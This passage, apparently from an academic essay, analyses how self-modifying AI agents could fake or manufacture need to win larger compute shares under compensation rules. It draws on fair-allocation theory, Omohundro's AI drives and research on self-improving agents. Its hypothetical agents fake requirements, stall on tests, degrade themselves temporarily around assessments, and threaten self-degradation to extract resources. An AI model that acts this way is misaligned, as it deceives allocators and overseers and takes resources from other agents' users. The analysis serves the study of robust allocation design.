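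Agent 6 turns pictures into speech. It can do this with a large model that requires 50 units or a small one that requires 10 and works almost as well, so the allocator grants it only 10. Agent 6 then deletes the adapter it needs to run the small model and applies for 50. If it was already running the large model out of its own share, its daily work stays the same, and it has given up only the alternative that justified the smaller grant.

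Cohen argues that someone who cannot be blamed for a disadvantage but could now overcome it may ask for help with overcoming it, but not for compensation for the disadvantage itself unless that would be cheaper. An allocator who followed this principle would provide the units to reinstall the adapter if only a few were needed. Agent 6 could therefore increase its claim only by making the change hard to reverse, for instance by also rewriting itself to reject the adapter. It would then have combined real degradation with something like a costly requirement.

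At most 40 of the 50 units are manufactured, because agent 6 needed 10 units from the start. The authorship condition clearly holds for the increase. The other conditions depend on what else the agent gained by the deletion. If the small model had been sending users' pictures to an outside company, the agent had a good reason to delete it and might have done so without any compensation. If the only benefit was a larger claim, it is hard to see what other motive the agent could have had.

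Agent 7 was trained in a simulated data centre where agents that stalled on difficult pictures received more computing power, finished more tasks and earned higher rewards. It now stalls with a real allocator too, although it could process the pictures without stalling. The agent has no plan to exploit anything and did not choose its training, but the authorship condition still holds because its own behaviour creates the appearance of need.

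It is unclear whether Agent 7 has the relevant motive. It stalls because stalling was rewarded in the past, but that explains how the habit arose and may not be its reason for stalling now. The lack of a plan does not settle the matter. Makitov and colleagues criticise the IPC's earlier definition of misrepresentation for treating intention as a premeditated plan, citing the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that people can act intentionally without premeditation. They also describe athletes who underperform with no wish to deceive anyone, because they are anxious or do not understand the instructions. Agent 7 might be stalling intentionally without a plan, or it might resemble these athletes.

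The dependence condition can be read in two ways in this case. Agent 7 would never have learned to stall if the simulation had not rewarded it, but it might keep stalling out of habit if the real allocator stopped paying for need today. If the agent stalls whether or not the allocator pays for need, the habit is closer to an innocent fault that training happened to create. If it stalls only where the allocator pays for need, its behaviour depends on the payment now, whether or not it has a plan. The definition gives no clear answer for an agent that stalls everywhere but somewhat more often where it is paid for need.

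The developers' purpose matters too. Makitov and colleagues consider a young athlete who underperforms because a controlling adult told them to, so the motive is the adult's. If agent 7's developers designed the simulation to win their agents larger shares later, they manufactured the need through the agent. If they only wanted agents to signal when stuck, perhaps nobody manufactured the need, but the other nine agents still lose as much as they would to deliberate fraud.

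## When manufacturing need pays

Suppose, for simplicity, that none of the ten agents starts with a special need, so each has 100 units of computing power and a conversion efficiency of 1. The allocator does not check claims or limit compensation. The economists cited below do not calculate what self-modifying agents would gain under the cost-covering and equal-outcome rules, so the figures for those gains are inferences from the formulas.

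### What a need costs the agent that adopts it

Suppose agent 2 adopts a requirement that uses 50 units, and the allocator uses the cost-covering rule. Like agent 1 with its speech model, agent 2 receives 145 units and has 95 left for its work. The other nine agents also have 95 each. Agent 2 has lost 5 units and the others have lost 45 between them, which accounts for the 50 units the requirement uses.

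In a group of n agents, a need that requires d units takes d/n from each agent, including the one that adopts it. Other agents' genuine needs don't change this amount, because the allocator subtracts the units for each need from the pool separately. So with full compensation, agent 5 would lose only 4 units by adopting its 40-unit overhead.

The payment alone therefore never makes a real and lasting need worthwhile. The agent must also get some other benefit from the need, worth more than d/n. Agent 2 would adopt its requirement for any private benefit above 5 units, although the benefit would have to exceed 50 to outweigh the whole group's loss. The gap widens as the group grows. Among 1,000 agents, an agent that adopts a 50-unit requirement loses only 0.05 units.

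Many of the real needs that agents adopt under this rule will therefore be close to ordinary moral hazard, because the agent must want the thing that the others compensate it for. An agent that wants only the compensation does better by faking a need. If agent 2 pretends to have the requirement, it keeps all 145 units. Its gain of 45 units comes entirely from the other nine and grows with the size of the claim. A false need of 200 units would leave agent 2 with 280.

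### When every agent does the same

Now suppose each of the ten agents can adopt a 50-unit requirement that would give it a private benefit worth 20 units. An agent that had to cover all 50 units itself would never adopt it. Under the cost-covering rule, an agent that adopts it gives up only 5 units and gets a benefit worth 20, so it gains 15 whatever the others do.

A single adopter ends up with the equivalent of 115 units, while the others have 95. Each further adoption takes another 5 units from everyone. With four adopters, those four are back at 100 and the other six agents have 80. When all ten have adopted the requirement, the allocator spends 500 units on requirements, and each agent has 50 left plus a benefit worth 20, for a total of 70 instead of the original 100. Yet any agent that gave up its requirement alone would fall to 55.

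This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by acting selfishly, although all would be better off if none did. It arises whenever the private benefit is between d/n and d.

People face the same incentive when they split a restaurant bill. In *The Inefficiency of Splitting the Bill*, Gneezy, Haruvy and Yafe tested how they respond by inviting groups of six people, recruited around the Technion campus in Israel, to lunch at a popular restaurant. Some groups learned that everyone would pay for their own meal, some that they would split the bill equally, and some that they would eat for free. The diners wrote down their orders separately, without talking. Those who paid for themselves ordered an average of 37.3 shekels' worth of food, compared with 50.9 for those who split the bill (about 36% more) and 82.3 for those who ate for free.

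The researchers also asked some of the groups beforehand how they wanted to pay, and 80% of these diners preferred to pay individually. They would rather have avoided the dilemma, but they exploited the others when they had to split the bill.

In another test, each diner paid a sixth of their own bill and the researchers paid the rest. Ordering more cost the diner the same as under an equal split but cost the other diners nothing. If people who split the bill had been holding back out of consideration for the others, these diners should have ordered more. They did, averaging 57.4 shekels' worth, but the difference was not statistically significant, and only 12 people took part. The experiment gives little sign of restraint, but the diners mostly did not know each other and shared only one meal. Agents that share a pool month after month could notice who keeps adopting new requirements and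 respond.

If all ten agents instead falsely claim a need of 50 units, the allocator grants each of them 50 for the need and 50 as an equal share. Each again ends up with 100 units, and nothing is wasted. But if nine agents lie, the one that refuses to gets only 55 units, while the others get 105 each.

Agents with genuine needs also lose their protection. Suppose agent 1 really needs 50 units for its speech model and the other nine falsely claim the same. Each agent receives 100 units, so agent 1 has 50 left for its work while the others have 100. An equal split would have given the same result, so the false claims cancel the compensation the rule was meant to provide.

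### Lower efficiency under the equal-outcome rule

Let agent 2's efficiency be c while the other agents stay at 1. The formula for the equal-outcome rule then gives:

agent 2's share = R / (1 + (n − 1)c)

everyone's outcome = c × agent 2's share

If agent 2 lowers its efficiency to 0.5, it receives about 181.8 units and everyone's outcome falls from 100 to about 90.9. If it lowers its efficiency to 0.01, it turns itself into the reversed utility monster: it receives about 917 units, and everyone's outcome falls to about 9.

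The same holds when returns diminish or follow some other pattern. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer define the rule for any outcomes that rise continuously with resources, without limit, and start from zero. The argument from their definition has four steps:

1. To reach any given outcome, agent 2 now needs more computing power than before, while the other agents need the same amount as before.
2. Keeping everyone at the old outcome would take more than the 1,000 units available, so the common outcome has to fall.
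3. Each of the other nine needs less computing power to reach this lower outcome, so the allocator gives them less.
4. The shares still add up to 1,000 units, so agent 2 must receive more.

Real degradation therefore raises an agent's resources but lowers its outcome, so an agent that values only the outcome the allocator equalises has no reason to degrade itself. Because the rule gives everyone in the group the same outcome, such an agent can improve its own only by improving everyone else's.

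Rules that compromise between equal shares and equal outcomes do not change this conclusion. They equalise an index that rises whenever an agent's resources and outcome both rise. Real degradation can only lower the index level the group reaches, so agent 2 cannot end up with more of both. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer prove that the least able claimant's share is smallest under an equal split and largest under the equal-outcome rule. If agent 2 drops to 0.5, any compromise therefore gives it between 100 and 181.8 units and an outcome between 50 and 90.9.

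Not every rule gives more resources to less efficient claimants, either. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer give the example of battlefield triage, where an army that wants to save as many soldiers as possible spends no physician time on those very unlikely to survive. Under such a rule, a claimant would want to appear easier to help than it is.

The equal-outcome rule gives agent 2 no reason to damage itself, but it greatly reduces how much the agent loses by being careless. If its efficiency halved, agent 2 would lose 50, half its outcome, under an equal split, but only about 9 under the equal-outcome rule. If preventing this takes maintenance that the agent counts as a loss of 20, it will maintain its code under an equal split and neglect it under the equal-outcome rule. The equal-outcome rule also gives it little reason to improve. Doubling its efficiency to 2 would double its outcome to 200 under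 an equal split, but raise it only to about 105 under the equal-outcome rule, because the allocator would give most of the gain to the other nine agents.

### Exceptions

The result applies to agents whose loss is real, lasting and correctly measured, and which care only about the outcome that the rule equalises. If any of these conditions fails, an agent can gain by degrading itself.

Agent 2 might also value its computing power as a reserve for urgent jobs of a different kind, at which it is as efficient as ever. Halving its efficiency at ordinary work lowers its outcome by about 9 but brings it about 82 more units of computing power. This is worthwhile if agent 2 values each extra unit of reserve at more than a ninth of a unit of outcome. The threshold is a ninth however far its efficiency falls, because agent 2 gains exactly the units that the other nine agents lose, and each of them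 loses as many units as agent 2 loses in outcome. In a group of 1,000 agents, the threshold would be only 1/999, so even a slight interest in holding resources could make it worthwhile for an agent to ruin its own efficiency.

The agent can also gain if its true loss is smaller than the loss for which it is compensated. For agents that start out alike, with an efficiency of 1, the same condition holds under both rules:

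true loss < compensated loss × (n − 1) / n

With ten agents, an agent gains by manufacturing need only if its true loss is less than nine tenths of the compensated loss. Under the cost-covering rule, the loss is the cost of the need, so an agent that claims 50 units gains if the need really costs less than 45. Under the equal-outcome rule, the loss is the fall in efficiency, averaged over the period that the payment covers.

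A false need meets the condition easily because its true loss is zero. The table compares real and false needs, assuming the agent gains nothing else from them.

| What agent 2 does | Agent 2 receives | Agent 2's outcome | Each other agent's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims no need | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Really adopts a 50-unit need (cost-covering) | 145 | 95 | 95 |
| Fakes a 50-unit need (cost-covering) | 145 | 145 | 95 |
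| Really drops to 0.5 (equal-outcome) | 181.8 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Pretends to drop to 0.5 (equal-outcome) | 181.8 | 181.8 | 90.9 |
| Really drops to 0.01 (equal-outcome) | 917.4 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Pretends to drop to 0.01 (equal-outcome) | 917.4 | 917.4 | 9.2 |

The greatest difference is in the last two rows. Of all the options in the table, agent 2 does worst by actually dropping to 0.01 and best by pretending to.

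Temporary degradation lies between the two. If the payment covers a month and agent 2 restores itself halfway through, its average outcome is about 136 if it dropped to 0.5 under the equal-outcome rule, or 120 if it adopted a 50-unit need under the cost-covering rule. If changing back and forth costs nothing, the agent gains from any degradation that lasts less than nine tenths of the period.

The allocator may also overestimate a loss that is real and lasting. Suppose agent 2 deletes its routine for shrinking pictures, and the allocator then tests it on very large ones and measures an efficiency of 0.5. Most of the pictures in agent 2's daily work are small, so its efficiency there is 0.9. It receives about 182 units and reaches an outcome of about 164, without having lied or repaired anything. An agent that can choose how to degrade itself would look for changes that lower its efficiency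 as much as possible on the test and as little as possible in its daily work.

An agent might also want to harm the others. Under the cost-covering rule, if it adopts a useless 50-unit requirement, it loses 5 units and the others lose 45 in total. Under the equal-outcome rule, it can lower everyone else's outcome by about 91 by dropping to 0.01, but its own outcome falls by the same amount.

Finally, an agent can gain just by threatening to degrade itself. Agent 2 could demand 2 units from each of the others and threaten to adopt the 50-unit requirement if they refuse. Each would lose 2 units by complying and 5 if agent 2 carried out the threat, so they have reason to comply if they believe it. If they all complied, agent 2 would have 118 units and no special need. They might doubt the threat, because agent 2 would also lose 5 units by carrying it out. But an agent that edits its own code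 could remove that doubt by installing the change in advance and setting it to take effect unless the others hand over the units.

### Destroying and hiding what one owns

Economists have studied a similar strategy in markets, where a trader can sometimes gain by destroying part of its own stock. *Manipulation of market equilibrium via endowments* (Lahiri, 2008) gives an example with two traders, and the following numbers satisfy its conditions. Trader A owns six units of a good, and trader B owns none but has money. Each values the first two units at 5 apiece and any further units at 1.

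If A brings all six units to the market, the price is 1, because each trader can have the two units it values highly, with two left over. A might keep three units, worth 11 to it, and sell three for 3, for a total of 14. If A first destroys three units, the good becomes scarce and the price rises to 5. A can then keep two units, worth 10, and sell one for 5, for a total of 15. A gains 1 by destroying half its stock, while B's gain from trade falls from 8 to 0.

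A does even better if it only hides the three units and uses them after the trade. It then ends up with 18 to 22, depending on how many of the remaining units it sells.

According to *Manipulation via Withholding* (Yi, 1991), Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1979 that withholding goods is a problem for every allocation mechanism that is Pareto optimal and individually rational, which means that no trader ends up worse off than if it had kept what it owned. William Thomson proved in 1987 that the problem persists when traders can recover only part of what they withhold. Yi then showed that neither result requires individual rationality. Thomson has since returned to the subject in *Allocation rules are very generally vulnerable to the strategic withholding of endowments* (2024).

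Destroying goods is easier to prevent than withholding them. Lahiri describes an allocation in which one trader, the "dictator", takes the entire gain from trade and every other trader receives goods worth exactly as much to it as its own. Nobody can gain by destroying goods under this allocation, but a trader other than the dictator may still gain by withholding them.

Destroying units resembles real degradation, and withholding them resembles faking a need. Under the cost-covering rule, the payoffs are also the same in each case. Suppose each of the ten agents puts its 100 units into a pool, which the allocator divides equally. If agent 2 first destroys 50 of its units, all ten agents end up with 95, as they do when it really adopts a 50-unit need. If it hides the 50 units instead, it gets 95 from the pool and has 145 in total, as it does when it fakes the need. Pooling can leave an agent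 with less than it brought. Postlewaite's result covered only mechanisms that rule this out, so Yi's extension matters here.

But group size affects the strategies differently. Lahiri notes that a single trader in a competitive economy has very little effect on the price, so the trader gains little by destroying goods. Under a compensation rule, manufacturing need becomes more attractive as the group grows, because the agent bears a smaller share of the loss.

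Agents may also manipulate a rule together without destroying or faking anything. *New variable-population paradoxes for resource allocation* (Thomson, 2012) examines traders who stay away from the market, merge their goods or split them with an outsider. In one example, three traders own 100, 100 and 140 units of each of two goods. If all three trade, the first two end up with a combined 120 units of one good and 280 of the other. If the second trader stays at home and the two combine their goods afterwards, they have 157.5 and 285. An allocator who looks for gains by individual agents could miss this, because one agent changes its behaviour and another receives more from the rule.

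### Which losses the others must share

In the theory of fair allocation, Moreno-Ternero and Roemer call a principle about sharing losses "solidarity". They show that only the compromise rules and their two extremes satisfy all three of solidarity, impartiality and priority. Priority means that no claimant may have both more resources and a better outcome than another.

The solidarity axiom does not directly require the other nine agents to give up resources when agent 2's efficiency falls. It requires that when new members join a group, whether or not the amount of resources also changes, the original members all gain, all lose or all stay as they were. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer show that this is equivalent to two simpler requirements. Everyone must gain when total resources grow, and if some members leave with their combined share, the rule must divide it among them as before. Neither requirement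 covers a change in an existing member's ability.

An earlier draft, *Impartiality, Solidarity, and Priority in the Theory of Justice* (Moreno-Ternero and Roemer, 2004), had a separate axiom for such a change, called agent monotonicity. If someone "becomes ill" and receives more than before, everyone else must contribute. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer prove that a rule that satisfies this axiom and treats equally able people equally must give less able people at least as much as abler ones.

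The later version of solidarity can still apply indirectly to agent 2's case, though Moreno-Ternero and Roemer do not make this argument. If agent 2 leaves with its 100 units, the other nine keep their shares. If a less efficient agent then arrives with the same amount, solidarity requires the nine to gain together, lose together or stay as they were. The allocator therefore cannot reduce only some of their shares, but solidarity alone does not require it to reduce any.

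Chun, Jang and Ju (2014), in *Priority, solidarity and egalitarianism*, explicitly cover changes in ability and arrive at the same class of rules. They keep the membership fixed and require that an agent's share not fall when it becomes more disabled. They also require that when anyone's ability or the total amount changes, all agents whose abilities are unchanged gain or lose together. Jang and Ju (2025), in *Priority, solidarity, and egalitarianism in the capability approach*, start from a stronger principle, that a person who becomes more disabled should receive more resources if nothing else changes. Their model also allows for several kinds of functioning, as Sen's approach does.

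An agent that degrades itself fits these descriptions of someone who has become more disabled. The axioms of Chun and colleagues guarantee that it won't lose resources, and that if it receives more, all the other agents will contribute. These guarantees are attractive as protection against misfortune, but they also protect an agent that caused its own loss.

Moreno-Ternero and Roemer accepted a limit of this kind in 2010, writing that their ethical axioms would be justified only for equally deserving individuals. They suggested accounting for people's effort as a natural extension of the model. An agent that halves its efficiency to get a larger share is less deserving than one whose memory chip has failed. But the model, like Roemer's earlier one, leaves out the cause of the inefficiency, so its rules must treat both agents alike.

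## Whether an agent would choose to make itself worse

An agent can gain a lot by faking need or degrading itself temporarily, and in special cases it can gain from real degradation. These gains matter only if the agent is willing to pursue them, and an influential argument about self-modifying AI gives reason to think it would not want to make itself worse.

### Why an agent would protect its goals and efficiency

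Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives" to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He used "drives" to mean tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them.

Omohundro explained the reasoning in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), using a robot that wants only to win at chess. Changing its own software is unusually important for the robot because the change affects everything it does afterwards. If it makes its algorithms more efficient, it will play better forever. If it accidentally alters its goals, it may act badly forever, judged by its current goals. He therefore expects the robot to guard its utility function, the formula that scores outcomes by how much the robot wants them.

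Agent 2 would have the same reasons not to change itself. If it deleted the routine that shrinks pictures, it would do less with each unit of computing power. If it gave itself a love of full-resolution pictures, its future self would spend resources on something the present agent does not care about.

The argument about efficiency assumes, however, that an agent's resources do not depend on its efficiency. Under a compensation rule they do, so the drive to acquire resources can conflict with the drive to use them well. This is an inference, as Omohundro does not discuss such rules. If agent 2 permanently lowers its efficiency under the equal-outcome rule, its outcome still falls, and Omohundro's conclusion holds. But if it restores its efficiency soon after the assessment, it gains overall.

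Agent 2 might still refuse, because it may have several final goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its final goals as a whole. The same is true of computing power. A larger share would help agent 2 describe pictures, but if it also wants to treat the other nine agents' users fairly, taking computing power from those agents would work against that goal.

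### Three ways to value a changed future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) puts Omohundro's argument about goals into mathematical form. In its model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the utility function the agent will have at the next step. The world then responds with a percept, which is what the agent observes next. In a second version, the agent instead selects its next policy, the rule by which it chooses actions.

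Let u₁ be the agent's present utility function, u₂ the one it will have after its first action, and so on. Let γ be a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The agent could value its future in either of these ways:

by its future goals: u₂ + γu₃ + γ²u₄ + …

by its present goals: u₁ + γu₁ + γ²u₁ + …

In each sum, the successive terms score how things stand after the first action, the second action and so on. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent:

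- A hedonistic agent uses its future goals. Its best move is to adopt a utility function that gives every situation the top score. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it do this, after which it has no reason to play well.
- An ignorant agent uses its present goals but assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it does to itself. It is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident.
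- A realistic agent uses its present goals and correctly predicts how its modified self will act. It foresees that a permanently satisfied successor would win fewer games, so it leaves its utility function alone.

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" (Everitt et al., 2016) proves that an agent whose first policy is optimal will only switch to policies that are just as good by its original goals, provided it predicts how each modification would change its later behavior and judges the results by its current goals.

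The three agents would respond very differently to compensation, though none of them had it in mind. The hedonistic agent acquires the opposite of an expensive taste, so an allocator who equalised satisfaction would give it hardly anything. It would not mind unless it needed resources to survive. The ignorant agent might cripple itself and receive compensation, but it would meet only the authorship condition for manufactured need, since it had no motive.

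The realistic agent is the one that could exploit the rule. The proof that its modifications are harmless rests on the assumption that its observations do not depend on how it has modified itself. Everitt and colleagues call this assumption mainly technical, and reasonable as long as the agent's internals have some integrity. A compensation rule breaks it, because when agent 2 lowers its efficiency and the allocator measures the drop, agent 2 next observes a larger grant. A realistic agent would take that into account. Because it plans ahead and judges outcomes by its present goals, it would then have a reason to lower its efficiency.

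*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that a rational agent need not judge the future by its present goals. The reasoning is that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it by the time it goes unmet, so the agent never fails to pursue a goal it has. The paper claims only that abandoning a goal would not be instrumentally irrational, not that agents will do it.

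A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied with a version of one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing to prevent one.

The critic seems right about agents that care how the future turns out, which is the kind Omohundro had in mind. Even if Southan and colleagues are right, they have shown only that an agent can adopt a demanding requirement without being irrational. It would still need a reason to do so. Their argument also doesn't apply to an agent that keeps its goal but makes itself less efficient, because that agent still has the goal it is serving badly.

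### Changing goals to influence others

Omohundro allowed three exceptions to goal protection. An agent might have a goal that refers to its own stored utility function, or might delete part of that function to save memory. He thought both cases unlikely in practice. He credits the third exception to Carl Shulman: an agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge and reveal it to deter attackers.

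Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, extend this exception to bargaining, promises, threats and blackmail. Their argument can be set out in four premises:

1. A rational agent changes its utility function if and only if it expects to do better by its present one.
2. How well the agent does depends on how others treat it.
3. Others can at least partly observe its utility function, and they treat it accordingly.
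4. For some changes, the better treatment is worth more to the agent than what it loses because its successor has different goals.

The agent will therefore make such a change. Miller and colleagues argue that keeping its goals and behaving as the changed agent would may not be enough, because others may be responding to the goals themselves. In one of their examples, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would find any share below $80 unbearable will probably get $80 if the other agent knows this. If both agents adopt this strategy, neither gets anything.

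Miller and colleagues do not discuss compensation. Their argument extends to it only if the allocator sees the change, the agent gains more than it loses as judged by its present goals, and its successor continues to serve those goals. Suppose agent 2 now cares only about describing pictures, and it adopts a second final goal that takes 50 units to satisfy. Under the cost-covering rule, it receives 145 units. The change is worthwhile by its present goal only if its successor spends more than 100 of those units on descriptions, which leaves less than 45 for the new goal.

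The successor decides how to spend the units, though, and it really wants both things. If it meets the new goal in full, it has 95 units left for descriptions. If it splits its resources evenly between the two goals, it has only 72.5. Agent 2 would do better to adopt a goal that takes many units to satisfy but that its successor would hardly care about. The successor could truthfully report the preference, collect the 50 units and spend nearly all of them on descriptions. An allocator could guard against this by meeting the need directly instead of giving the agent units it can use for anything.

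Bargaining gives an agent a stronger reason to change its goals than compensation does. The agent that insists on $80 can spend all of it on what it wanted before, whereas a real need uses up resources. Its opponent also still prefers $20 to nothing after learning that the agent became stubborn on purpose, but an allocator who learns that agent 2 adopted a goal for the money has no such reason to pay. Agent 2 therefore wants the allocator to see its need but not why it has it, which is harder to arrange than simply being visible.

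An agent would do better still by faking the change. Miller and colleagues expect agents to prefer this when they can avoid detection, and expect others to look for evidence that is hard to fake. An agent could also actually change its goals and hide a program that later changes them back. But the modified agent would want to keep its new goals, so it would spend resources searching for any such program.

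A more open safeguard is for the agent to give its successor a strong aversion to any further change that would be worse by the original goals. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that agrees to care about thumbtacks as well. Without such an aversion, it might later agree to hate paperclips in exchange for more thumbtacks, because by then it would value the thumbtacks enough to accept. Agent 2 would have similar reason to worry about a series of burdensome requirements, each acceptable to the successor that adopts it.

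Competition makes these changes more likely. Miller and colleagues describe a starving city whose inhabitants learn that magic will end hunger for the 70% of them who mutilate themselves the most. If people cannot coordinate, nearly everyone either accepts death or mutilates themselves almost to death. An allocator who helped only the seven neediest of ten agents would create a similar contest. The agent ranked eighth could qualify by becoming slightly worse than the seventh, which would then have to respond. Agents could benefit from real degradation in such a contest, even though they do not under the equal-outcome rule.

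### Losing efficiency while keeping the goal

Omohundro and Miller's group both think that an agent judges a change by its present goals. They disagree only about how often a change of final goals would pass that test, so their disagreement doesn't apply to changes that leave final goals alone. An agent that always protects its goals could still lower its efficiency to get a larger share, and so could an agent that treats its goals as a bargaining tool.

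The theorem about realistic agents does not rule this out either. A policy in the model is a rule that assigns an action to each history, and the model leaves out the time and other resources that computation takes. Two programs that follow the same rule at different speeds therefore have the same policy, so the proof doesn't cover an agent that only slows down.

Lowering efficiency is also safer for the agent than changing its goals. An agent that has lost efficiency keeps its goals, so it will restore itself as soon as it can, whereas an agent that has changed its goals will resist changing them back. To restore itself, Agent 2 needs only a backup that it can still reinstall, not a hidden program. Temporary degradation therefore avoids the main risk Omohundro warned about.

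### Selection for neediness

Agents can also become needy without deciding to, as agent 7 did when training rewarded it for stalling. Selection between agents can have the same effect. For example, a large population might share an average of 100 units per agent under the cost-covering rule. A tenth of the agents habitually display a 50-unit need they do not have, and all agents use their units equally well. In each round, developers copy agents in proportion to the work they have done.

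In the first round, an agent that displays the need gets 145 units and every other agent gets 95. If p is the share of agents with the habit, then

p in the next round = p × (150 − 50p) / 100

The share rises from 10% to 14.5%, passes 50% after five rounds and exceeds 90% after nine. Average output stays at 100 units' worth of work, so developers who watched only the average would not notice the change.

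A real 50-unit need would not spread in this way, because an agent with that need has the same number of units left for its work as the others. It would spread if developers copied the agents with the largest allocations, perhaps because they took a large allocation as a sign of importance.

Biologists have studied a similar process in young birds. *Size matters but hunger prevails* reports that, in experiments, parents bring more food when their chicks beg more. Selection favours chicks that demand more than it suits their parents to give. *Benefits of Extra Begging Fail to Compensate for Immunological Costs* explains that begging should escalate from generation to generation if it does the chicks too little harm. In most models, honest begging is stable only if more intense begging does more harm and exaggeration carries a penalty. In the southern shrikes the paper describes, the benefits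 of extra begging did not make up for the harm to the chicks' immune systems.

*Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger* notes that more recent theory puts less weight on the harm that honest signallers actually suffer. Exaggerating must still do the chick more harm than good. An artificial agent that can stall or pad its requests with almost no harm to itself faces no natural penalty like the shrike's weakened immune system, so the allocator would have to impose one.

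What parents reward also matters. *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals* describes conditions in which some chicks are likely to die and parents may invest in the most valuable ones. Chicks then do better by advertising their strength, as the claimants do under battlefield triage.

An experiment with AI agents suggests that habits favored by selection can last. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) studies coding agents that modify themselves over generations, with a benchmark to score each version. When the researchers poisoned the benchmark, the agents that evolved under it wrote insecure code even on neutral tasks outside it, and the flaw persisted as they evolved further. The experiment concerned security rather than need, but it makes it plausible that agents rewarded for stalling on tests would keep stalling after those tests ended.

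### Owners who build needy agents

An owner can give an agent a requirement that takes a lot of resources to meet before the agent has any goals to protect. By Omohundro's argument, an agent that starts out wanting full-resolution pictures will defend that goal, which benefits the owner. Everitt and colleagues make the related point that realistic agents would resist designers who tried to correct a badly specified utility function.

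Owners may have innocent reasons for building an agent with needs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that well-intentioned people might give an AI system a goal of self-preservation because they want to interact with something more human-like. Such an agent might then need backups and spare machines, which a compensation rule could end up covering. I infer from the payoffs that owners would also build needy agents to collect compensation, but owners can sell whatever the agent needs, which agents acting alone cannot do.

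Suppose units of computing power can be traded, and agent 2's owner sells an image service for 50 units that takes only 10 to run. The owner makes agent 2 dependent on the service. Under the cost-covering rule, agent 2 receives 145 units, pays 50 to its owner and has 95 left. The owner makes a profit of 40 and can pass 10 of it back, so agent 2 ends up with 105 units and the owner with 30. The other nine agents lose 45 units in total. Both agent 2 and its owner have gained, although the need and the invoice are genuine.

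An outside vendor could make the same arrangement with a willing agent. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), also by Omohundro, gives the example of a very poor system that accepts payment for changing its goals to promote a marketer's products. If a compensation rule covers the cost of those products, even an agent that is not poor might accept such a payment.

### What current systems can change about themselves

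*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, treats the Gödel machine as the theoretical limit of self-improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in 2003 as a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite would raise its expected utility. Practical systems test their rewrites instead. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes two earlier coding agents that work this way. SICA modifies its own codebase with ordinary file-editing tools and has improved its benchmark results by doing so. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of self-modified agents and produces new ones from it.

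Self-modifying agents mostly change the software around a language model, known as its scaffolding or harness. In the systems that *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* covers, the model stays fixed while the agent edits its prompts, its tools and the code that connects them. Other systems also improve the model. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes "hyperagents" that can edit even the procedure they use to modify themselves.

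*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that existing self-evolving agents change only text, such as prompts, skill files and memory layouts, and so cannot repair faults in the underlying code. That seems too sweeping, since SICA edits its own codebase, but it suggests that many agents cannot edit theirs. The MOSS system rewrites source code by having a separate coding agent write the changes, while MOSS itself controls the order of the steps and judges each change.

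An agent that can edit its own scaffolding could already lower its efficiency in many of the ways agent 2 does in the examples. It could delete a routine that shrinks pictures, disconnect a store of saved results or add an instruction to its prompt to use full resolution. Changing its final goals would be harder, at least where they depend on tendencies in the model's weights that the agent cannot edit.

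Temporary degradation requires even less of an agent. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a change as self-evolution only if it has a lasting effect on how the agent solves later tasks. Disconnecting a tool for an hour would not qualify, but an assessment may take no longer than that.

These systems lack a reason to make themselves worse. Their developers look for changes that improve performance, so a slower version would normally lose out unless the score rewarded need. Developers also try to keep agents away from the scoring. Under the task prompt in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the agent must make one focused change to its runtime components and must not modify tests or evaluation infrastructure. That restriction helps against an agent that would tamper with a measurement, but an agent that wanted to perform badly when measured could obey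 it and still delete the routine that keeps it efficient.

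## What happened where need was rewarded

People have long faced rules that reward need, so they are a better source of evidence about manufactured need than today's coding agents. *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market (by Jason Snyder)* (2009), a post on a market design blog, reports that transplant surgeons sometimes doubted whether incentives mattered in medicine, because "no one chooses to become sick". They became easier to persuade after 2003, when some hospitals settled accusations that they had exaggerated how ill their patients were, and had to pay fines.

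The surgeons had a point, since those hospitals had not made anyone ill. In the best-documented cases, people mostly exaggerated a need rather than creating one. Agents that can easily undo a real change may behave differently.

### Hidden televisions

Many Indonesians work on farms or in informal jobs and have no record of their income. To decide who qualifies for cash transfers and other help, the government sends interviewers to people's homes about every three years to ask about things like the roof, the refrigerator and any motorcycles. It then uses a secret formula to predict each household's income from the answers. Economists call this a proxy-means test. A household can look poorer by owning less or by concealing what it owns.

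To find out which of these things people do, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, built an experiment into the 2015 round, which covered 25 million households. In each of the country's 34 provinces, the government added one question about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms in the house, and another about either active SIM cards or a modern toilet, with the choices made at random. The formula ignored the new answers, but the public didn't know that. The government repeats most questions from one round to the next, so households could expect to face the new ones again.

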